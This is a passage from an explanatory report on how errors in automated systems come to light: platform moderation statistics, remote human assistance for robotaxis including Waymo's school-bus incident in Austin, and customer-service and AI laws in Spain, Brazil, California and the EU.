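| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% | 0.17 | 30.0 |
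| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | no comparable figure | 20.9 |

The last two columns should match, but YouTube's report lists about 175 times as many actions as its database records do. Trujillo and colleagues assess the quality of the reporting, not of the moderation, and such gaps may come from different ways of counting. Still, the gaps make it impossible to tell which totals the percentages are based on. YouTube's recall figure would mean that its software caught between one and two of every thousand violations, which more likely reflects an odd calculation than real performance.

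Facebook's figures look more credible, and they show why a single accuracy figure is so uninformative. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but only 52% recall. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and that the software removes 520 of them along with 22 harmless posts. It has made 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%. Nearly all of its correct decisions were to leave harmless posts alone. If 96% precision held for all 172 million actions that Facebook reported over six months, almost 7 million of them would have been wrong.

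The records also don't reliably show whether a person took part in a decision. Facebook and Instagram still marked no action as fully automated, although their reports described heavy automation. X marked nearly all of its actions as not automated, though it often acted almost instantly. TikTok marked 91% of its actions as fully automated. A regulator couldn't use the database to find out how often a person sees a case before a ban.

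Comparing a platform's two sets of records can reveal only that they disagree, so it would miss a wrong number that appears in both. The 2025 paper by Tessa and colleagues therefore proposes that regulators or approved researchers also use Article 40 of the Act to obtain the moderated posts and compare them with the platform's records.

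## Driverless taxis and delivery robots: who steps in, and what is disclosed

Outsiders also can't tell how often remote workers help driverless cars. The fullest descriptions of this work are in letters that seven American companies sent in February and March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who had asked how their remote workers operate.

### How a vehicle gets help

Remote assistance is guidance that a distant worker gives to a vehicle that cannot decide what to do. The worker only advises, and the onboard software keeps control of the steering and brakes. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026), writing for a driverless truck company, compares the worker to a dispatcher who advises a truck driver about an unusual road closure.

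Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, explains the steps in the most detail. When a car meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a question to a pool of agents, and the system picks one certified for that kind of question. Questions range from whether the last passenger left the car dirty to how to get around an obstacle. The agent usually answers within seconds and returns to the pool. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving and, according to Waymo's letter to Markey, resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. It can also reject the advice. In one example, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

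Remote driving is different because a distant person directly controls the vehicle's movement. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey it allows this. As a last resort, its operators may take over a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla has reported at least one crash to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, as a remote operator collision. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move slowly, at 2 miles per hour, onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

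Some remote workers also deal with people. Tesla's operators can talk to riders over an audio link, whereas Motional's can't see or hear inside the cabin. Waymo has a senior team in the United States that is the closest thing a driverless taxi has to a human interface. After a collision, it speaks to riders and the police and arranges towing. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), when a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The student had minor injuries.

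Other help has to be physical. Waymo's current cars can't close their own doors, and they can't leave while a door is open (Euronews, *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*, 2026). In Atlanta, Waymo and the delivery platform DoorDash began a trial alerting nearby couriers to open doors. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) describes an offer of $6.25 for accepting the job and $5 more for finishing it. In Los Angeles, workers on the towing app Honk have earned up to $24 a door, though some spent up to an hour looking for the car. Unlike the ride-pooling drivers who apologize for the software's detours, these workers don't have to face a disappointed passenger. The work may not last, since Waymo expects its future cars to have automatic doors.

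Delivery vehicles use the same kind of help. Nuro, which started out with small delivery robots, told Markey that its assistants give limited, structured input and never drive. Waymo and DoorDash also announced a service around Phoenix in which Waymo cars take over the courier's main task of bringing customers their food. In Atlanta, couriers earn a few dollars for closing the doors of Waymo cars.

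### Seven companies and one unanswered question

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how many assistance sessions they had per mile or per trip, and how many of those sessions changed the vehicle's plan. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven refused to say. Their letters, which the office also published, show that they avoided the question in different ways. The table also gives the one-way delay, or latency, in sending information between vehicle and worker.

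| Company | How often people step in | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Said only that it "varies" | Not given |
| May Mobility | Called the figures confidential and potentially misleading | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Gave the mix of requests but not their number | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Withheld details for security and business reasons | 200 |
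| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets | Not given |
| Waymo | Called the raw number "not material" and the data a trade secret | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Did not address it | At worst 333 |

Motional's partial answer gives the mix of its remote interactions but not their number. In 2022, about 90% involved unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. If the number of other requests stayed the same, the total has fallen by 89%. If the number of requests about obstacles stayed the same and everything else grew, the total is 15 times as high. The percentages fit both explanations, but Motional's account of better lane changing makes the first much more likely.

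Markey's office emphasizes connection delays, but this is the weaker part of its report. The research it cites found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 2.3 meters in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 meters in 250. If the agent takes five seconds to look and answer, the car travels 78 meters, so the agent's response time matters far more than the connection delay. Many cars are standing still when they request help. Short delays matter most for a company that drives cars remotely, and Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

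One senator's office, which wants tighter regulation of the industry, wrote the report and interpreted the companies' silence unfavorably. But the report's main finding is correct and easy to check against the letters.

### What Waymo's numbers allow

Waymo also published its reply to Markey's questions on its blog. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each week drive more than four million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides. About half of the agents work in the Philippines.

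With 70 agents on duty at all times, Waymo has 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent hours a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes for each of its 400,000 weekly rides. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, they spend 200,000 hours a week on the road, and agents could attend to them for no more than 6% of that time. That is too little for agents to be secretly driving the cars from an office, as some skeptics suspect.

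The same figures are of very little use for estimating how often the cars need help. Suppose agents are busy half the time they are on duty. If a request takes 20 seconds, they could answer more than a million a week, or 2.6 per ride. If it takes three minutes, they could answer about 118,000, or one for every three or four rides. Neither estimate distinguishes checking for litter from guiding a car through a crash scene.

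A weekly average also doesn't show the hours when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm what they had detected. Waymo admitted that the spike in requests created a backlog, and that slow responses added to congestion. As a rough illustration, if each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each send one request every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute, and after ten minutes 600 are waiting. The cars can resolve some of these requests themselves, but those that can't may be blocking a junction.

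### A wrong answer about a school bus

In one case, an agent's answer made a Waymo car illegally pass a stopped school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The oncoming Waymo, which was empty, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

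A Waymo car sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them driven by people. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB is investigating the cause.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driver's license and whether a slow connection was to blame. Both explanations are less likely because the agent was in the United States. Waymo's agents without American licenses are in the Philippines, and its American centers have the faster connection. A more basic problem is that the software's ability to reject advice could not help here. A car can refuse a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but this car asked about the bus because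 it could not identify the scene with confidence, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

It is also unclear how much blame the agent deserves. Waymo rates its agents on correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies those who make mistakes until they retrain. An agent who had a poor image and a few seconds to judge it would be in a moral crumple zone, but the NTSB has not yet said what the agent saw.

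On a bus's camera, the episode looks the same as a software fault that Waymo had already reported. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on before the bus had turned off its signals. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and said it had finished updating them in mid-November. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo can use its logs to tell whether a car moved off because of faulty software, which needs another update, or because of a wrong answer, which calls for better questions, images or training.

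Those logs are better than most support centers'. Waymo says it records every interaction between an agent and a car and checks samples for quality, so it probably knows roughly how often its agents give wrong answers. The public learned about this wrong answer because the bus had cameras and the school district reported the violations.

### A failure or normal operation?

Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims that their cars are autonomous. Waymo replies that a car may ask for more context even when it could confidently proceed. Which view fits a given request depends on what the car would have done without an answer. A car that would have driven on safely only got a second opinion, but one that would have sat behind a parked van for twenty minutes needed a person to finish the trip. In other cases the agent may prevent an accident or, as in Austin,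 cause a violation. Waymo is right about the raw number, because a single total for all these cases would be of little use to the public. That is a reason to publish the requests by type and outcome, and Waymo already tracks them by city and time of day.

Someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi should care more about crashes. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers had in the same areas. This is strong evidence for the safety of the service as a whole, but it measures the cars and their helpers together, so it can't show how the cars would do if help came late or the fleet grew much faster than the staff.

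In California, what companies must report depends on how the rules define a failure. Companies testing cars there used to report each "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required it. Remote advice leaves that mode on, so it would not have counted. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped these reports because they mixed precautionary takeovers with real faults, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). Companies now report a system failure only when a test driver takes over after a malfunction, so cars without a test driver produce no such reports.

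Companies must also report when a driverless car becomes immobilized. The department's explanation of the manual interventions involved covers people who drive the car, on board or remotely, but doesn't mention advice. If the Austin incident had happened in California, it probably wouldn't have appeared in either set of reports. Under the new rules, a police officer who saw it could have sent the company a notice of noncompliance.

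The rules do give the state more means of oversight. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists training requirements for remote assistants, a 30-second limit for answering emergency services, and reports of miles driven. The mileage reports matter because the state can use them to convert counts into rates, as San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA (2025), had argued.

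At the federal level, remote help becomes known mainly after a crash. Waymo and Zoox deserve some credit for not asking NHTSA to keep the descriptions in their crash reports confidential, but an incident like the one in Austin produces no crash report. In March, Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill that would set standards and reporting requirements for it. In July, the administration was still developing safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A separate bill that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced in January would require companies to report miles, injuries and unplanned stoppages. Those reports could reveal cars that waited too long for a remote answer, but not cars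 that kept driving after receiving a wrong one.

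## Rules and designs meant to bring errors to light

Markey's bills would require companies to tell regulators more about their driverless cars. Lawmakers concerned with customer service have mostly created a right for customers to reach a person. In the hypothetical chain that began with 10,000 errors, half of the customers who noticed a mistake never complained or never reached a worker. A right to reach a person could help them, but it doesn't help customers who never notice a mistake, and it doesn't require workers to record the mistakes they hear about.

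### Spain, Brazil and California

Spain has one of the most detailed laws. Law 10/2025 bans companies from serving customers only through answering machines or similar software (BOE, 2025). Customers can ask for a person at any point in a call or chat, including at the main menu. Anyone unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor during the same conversation, and the law forbids the company to hang up because of a long wait. The law took effect on December 28, 2025, but companies have until December 28, 2026 to comply (KPMG, 2026), so nobody can yet tell how well it works.

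The rule on waiting times is ambiguous because it requires companies to answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average". This could mean that 95 of every 100 customers each wait less than three minutes, or that the fastest 95 have an average wait below three minutes. Under the second reading, a company could comply even if 50 customers waited ten seconds and 45 waited five and a half minutes, because the average would be 2.7 minutes.

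Other parts of the Spanish law may do more to bring errors to light. Moffatt could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had said only because of a screenshot. A Spanish customer who complains gets a case number and can demand a receipt showing the content, date and time of the complaint. If the complaint comes by phone or instant message and the customer agrees, the company must record it. The law treats a complaint as a complaint whatever the company calls it internally, so a manager can't hide complaints by filing them as "incidents". The company also has to prove that it complied.

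The law requires companies to identify why customers are dissatisfied, keep a record of the causes, and publish a yearly evaluation of their customer service with an outside audit. Financial companies are exempt from these last duties. Other companies' evaluations cover standards such as waiting times but don't have to include the share of wrong answers. The record of causes could include the chatbot's mistakes, but only those that made a customer dissatisfied.

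Brazil's new customer service rules took effect on November 2, 2026 (Brasil de Fato's *Novas regras do SAC entram em vigor com exigência de atendimento humano*, 2026). They cover federally regulated services such as phone companies, banks and airlines. Ricardo Morishita, the national consumer secretary, told O Globo that during the pandemic regulators had relaxed customers' right to speak to a person, and that they no longer had a reason to (GDA's *Decreto determina que sac tenha atendente humano*, 2026).

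*Governo põe limite a chatbots e garante atendimento humano nos SACs* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the decree lets companies use AI to sort complaints and even settle them, but requires them to offer a person at every level of the menu, from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day. On the phone, at least 80% of customers who ask for a person must reach one within 20 seconds and the rest within five minutes, unless a sector's regulator sets other limits.

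Under the Brazilian decree, the worker who takes over a case must also be able to see its history, and the company may not make customers repeat their story without a documented technical reason. Companies must keep recordings and messages for at least 90 days and give them to the customer or a regulator on request. Regulators could use these records to find silent errors in conversations that nobody complained about, but it is unclear whether they will.

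California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in*, these companies must let customers request a person through their website during business hours, make a "good-faith effort" to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day, and tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

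A $5,000 fine is 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, but a thousand proven violations could cost almost $10 million. Much therefore depends on whether customers' complaints can be proved. One Slashdot reader predicted that companies would schedule a call for the next day and then claim that the customer hadn't picked up. The term "good faith" makes such cases harder to win, whereas in Spain the company would have to show that it had called.

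Other American proposals are less advanced. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require call centers to disclose their use of AI and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. Texas House Bill 914 would only require businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*.

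Telling customers that software produced an answer is easy, and it could make some of them check an answer they would otherwise have trusted. But in experiments by Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, customers accepted a poor offer more readily when it came from a machine, so disclosure may also make customers less likely to object to a low refund.

### What a right to a person costs

Gartner's early 2026 customer survey found strong support for such rights. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports that 87% of customers considered it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a person, though 50% also found that generative AI made service easier. The 87% doesn't show how many people would use the option, since people can call it essential without intending to use it. When customers who were unwilling to use AI were asked what might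 change their minds, they most often named the ability to switch to a person. Making that switch easy may therefore lead more people to try the software.

Businesses opposed the California bill. The CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the state's chamber of commerce and its allies, warned of high compliance costs and possibly worse service. The warning has some merit. In the invented support center, the software finished 720 of 1,000 contacts and left the staff with 3,200 minutes of work. If one in ten of those 720 customers now asks for a person, the staff have another 380 minutes of work, or 12% more. Without extra hiring, customers wait longer, including those with the hardest problems.

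The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) attacked an earlier version of the bill, which limited waits to five minutes. A fixed limit forces a company to staff for its worst hour. An airline that needs 50 agents on a normal afternoon and 200 in a snowstorm would have to pay 150 people to sit idle on normal afternoons or break the law during snowstorms. The final version largely meets this objection by letting a company offer an appointment instead, but the customer may then have to wait a day, and some will give up.

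The union that sponsored the bill, a district of the Communications Workers of America, also had its own interest, because a right to reach a person protects its members' jobs (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*, 2026). That doesn't make the right a bad idea, but AB 1609 is designed mainly to keep people available and contains little meant to find errors. For example, a worker can answer within 15 minutes and correct the chatbot's wrong date without recording the mistake.

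### Automated decisions in European data law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person reach a human reviewer, give their side and contest the result.

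Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by software. Companies could avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software decides, so European data protection regulators require that the employee have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make it easier to use the exception for decisions needed for a contract.

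Article 22 can bring an error in a loan refusal to light if the applicant suspects one and objects. It does not help a customer who is given the wrong refund deadline, because a wrong answer to a question is not a decision, and a loss of €40 is unlikely to count as significant.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act, companies have duties even if no customer objects. Since August 2, 2026, makers of chatbots have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Most of the stronger duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score borrowers, select job applicants or decide on welfare benefits. These duties were supposed to begin on the same day, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for these uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

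| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Step it could repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The system's maker | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and resist trusting it too much | A worker sees that the AI is at fault |
| 26 | The organization using it | Assign trained people with real authority to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the maker about risks | Someone passes the error to those who can fix it |
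| 73 | The system's maker | Report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days | A regulator hears about the error |
| 86 | The organization using it | On request, explain the AI's role in a harmful decision and the main reasons for it | The person affected notices the error |

Articles 73 and 86 are in a different part of the Act from the other two, but both apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect before the postponed dates.

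Suppose a bank's scoring system rejects an applicant in 2028 because it has mixed up two people with the same name. Under Article 86, the applicant can ask for the main reasons and may spot somebody else's debts among them. The employee who oversees the system must have the authority to reverse the decision. The bank must then tell the maker if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, and the logs show what data the system used. These rules give the applicant a better way to get an error corrected than most call centers do. But the person who oversees the system may work in another building, and the employee across the desk from the applicant may have little or no say in the decision.

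This chain doesn't cover ordinary wrong answers. A shop's support chatbot isn't on the high-risk list, so most of the duties don't apply to it. Even if it were, Article 73 would cover only serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If a chatbot's wrong answers cost 10,000 customers €15 each, they lose €150,000 in total, but none of them suffers serious harm.

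The threshold is reasonable for individual reports. Without it, a bank that handles two million conversations a month and gets 1% of them wrong would have to send the authorities 20,000 reports a month, more than they could read. Requiring companies to report an estimated error rate would make more sense. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish something similar for content moderation, which has raised problems of definition, but it doesn't cover a shop's customer service.

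The AI Act could also fail to cover a European system like Robodebt. The Act lists decisions about welfare benefits as high-risk, but its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and Robodebt's averaging was arithmetic that officials had specified. Article 22 of the GDPR would protect people better because it applies to any software.

### Oversight as cover for a flawed system

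Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms, and identified two problems. First, people often accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones. Second, because the policies assume that oversight works, they give agencies and vendors a justification for using systems that would otherwise be unacceptable, and the overseer can be blamed when something goes wrong.

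Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. It would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

Green writes about governments, but some evidence from business fits his argument. Sainsbury's reassured shoppers that trained staff review every facial recognition alert, and then blamed the staff when shoppers were wrongly ejected. In the car experiments by Awad and colleagues, participants blamed a machine less when a person was supposed to supervise it. Overriding a machine also takes some courage. Pegah Moradi, who led the study of self-checkout cashiers, points out in Siegel Family Endowment's *The Human in the Loop* that a referee who overrules a line-calling system may anger people who trust the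 technology more than the referee.

One reply to Green is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which can change. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, enough information about the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. The Waymo agent who wrongly answered the question about the school bus had the power to keep the car waiting, but may have lacked a clear image. A courier has neither the power nor the information. These four conditions help identify the weak point in a particular job, but they do little to answer Green, who asks for evidence that they have been met.

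The results from Alibaba are a better answer, at least for some tasks. Workers there kept customers satisfied when they took over problems the AI couldn't solve, but they were solving those problems themselves. Green's evidence mostly concerns people who check a machine's recommendation, which is harder to do well because the recommendation influences them. This suggests companies should have people settle whole cases rather than approve a machine's answers.

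Another reply is that the alternative may be no person at all. Hanson's accounts at Meta show what can happen when users can't appeal to anyone. But Green argues against treating people's presence as proof that a system is safe, not for removing them. A company can misuse a right to reach a person in the same way, by pointing to its phone line whenever someone asks about its chatbot's error rate. Green's criticism seems right wherever the overseer has only seconds per case or sees only the machine's output.

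### Making errors easier to report

Companies can fix several steps in the reporting process without waiting for a law. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 hypothetical errors, 108 of which reached the people who run the system, and changes one probability at a time.

| Change | Chance before and after | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 108 |
| A right to reach a person | Complaining and reaching a worker: 0.5 to 0.75 | 162 |
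| An "AI error" category and paid time to use it | Recording the error: 0.3 to 0.9 | 324 |
| Every recorded error goes to the people who run the system | Passing it on: 0.2 to 0.9 | 486 |
| All three | | 2,187 |

The right to a person helps least in this example, though it is the only one of these repairs that lawmakers have widely adopted. Different starting numbers could change the order, but the effects always multiply, so each repair helps more once a company has made the others. Even all three together miss 78% of the errors, mostly because 6,000 customers never noticed anything wrong.

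An "AI error" category is easy to add, but workers will ignore it if each report takes three minutes to fill in. In a chat, the software already has the transcript, so the worker could mark the wrong sentence. If that took ten seconds, ten reports would take less than two minutes of a shift instead of half an hour. Phone agents need more time to report an error, and employers that measure handling time should not count the time spent on reports.

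Handing customers over to a person earlier also helps, since workers at Alibaba did less for customers who arrived already angry. Legal rights to reach a person leave the timing to customers, many of whom won't ask until they are annoyed. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, advises companies not to make AI a mandatory first step for every issue, and to let it attempt a solution only when its confidence is high. The confidence threshold works if the software is usually right when its confidence is high, but a chatbot that relies on an outdated policy page can be confident in a wrong answer.

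Vendors are starting to sell software with the handover to a person built in. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) names Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, and reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, so companies don't pay for both the AI's failed attempt and the person who takes over. But a vendor that earns money only when its AI finishes the conversation has a reason to make the software delay handing customers to a person.

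### Protected reports on the model of aviation

Workers will still keep quiet if a report can hurt them. Aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

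The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. A year later it handed the job to NASA, so that pilots wouldn't have to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports, and NASA removes the names before anyone else sees them. A pilot who accidentally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA has received more than two million reports and sends out alerts about the hazards they describe.

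A version for customer service would have workers report to someone outside their chain of command, such as an industry body or a regulator, and would protect workers who broke procedure by overriding the AI. Under Robodebt, by contrast, Taylor's warnings went to the department running the scheme.

The comparison has limits. Pilots have a strong reason to report a hazard that could kill them, whereas an agent who reports a wrong refund deadline gains nothing. ASRS can warn people but can't order anyone to fix a problem, so it wouldn't have helped where leaders already knew and did nothing. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a hazard is. Flying has become safer for many reasons, so nobody can say precisely how much ASRS contributed. For customer service, protected reports would probably be most useful for serious patterns, such as a rule that staff must ignore customers' evidence,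 and least useful for everyday mistakes.

### Checking the cases nobody escalated

Only random checks can find the 6,000 errors that no customer noticed. As with a platform's removed posts, a sample of about 1,000 cases gives a usable estimate of the error rate.

Reviewers can't rely on transcripts alone, so they would also have to check what happened to the order afterward or call the customer. If each case takes 15 minutes, 1,000 cases take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. A large bank could easily afford that every quarter. Spain's yearly audit is the closest legal equivalent, but the auditors check whether the company measured its service accurately, not whether its answers were right.

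Publishing how often people step in would help outsiders judge a service, but all seven driverless vehicle companies that Markey asked refused to do so. A company could lower this number by making its cars ask for help less often or by hiding the button for reaching a person, which would make the service worse. The number would be more useful if companies also published the error rate from a random sample, because that rate would rise if a company stopped asking for help.

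### Consulting workers without watching them

Workers often know where a system will fail before it is installed. When managers at Commonwealth Bank planned to cut jobs, staff correctly said that calls were rising. Yet hardly any of the Korean call center workers in the union survey said management had consulted them. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to take their advice. German law goes further by requiring the works council's agreement before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance.

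Moradi told the Siegel Family Endowment that unions and collective bargaining matter more broadly than rules for a particular machine. Her example of such a rule is SB 1446, a failed California bill that would have required one employee for every two self-checkout machines. She also wants a better safety net, because workers who can't afford to quit have little power to refuse a bad system. She argues that companies should protect workers' discretion instead of fearing it, because a worker who can only say that the system won't allow something makes the whole organization look bad.

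Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that ride-pooling drivers who use their discretion to invent explanations or adjust routes may treat passengers inconsistently or unfairly. The company can't correct problems it doesn't know about, but recording every apology and shortcut would amount to surveillance, and drivers would learn to hide them.

A company can reduce this risk by collecting data on the software's decisions rather than on the workers. It could ask passengers after a detour whether they understood the reason, and group the answers by route and time of day, leaving out drivers' names. Removing names may not be enough at a small depot, where everyone knows who drives on Sunday nights. Sohn and colleagues suggest reconsidering who should explain automated decisions. If the app explained them, the company would have less reason to monitor the driver.
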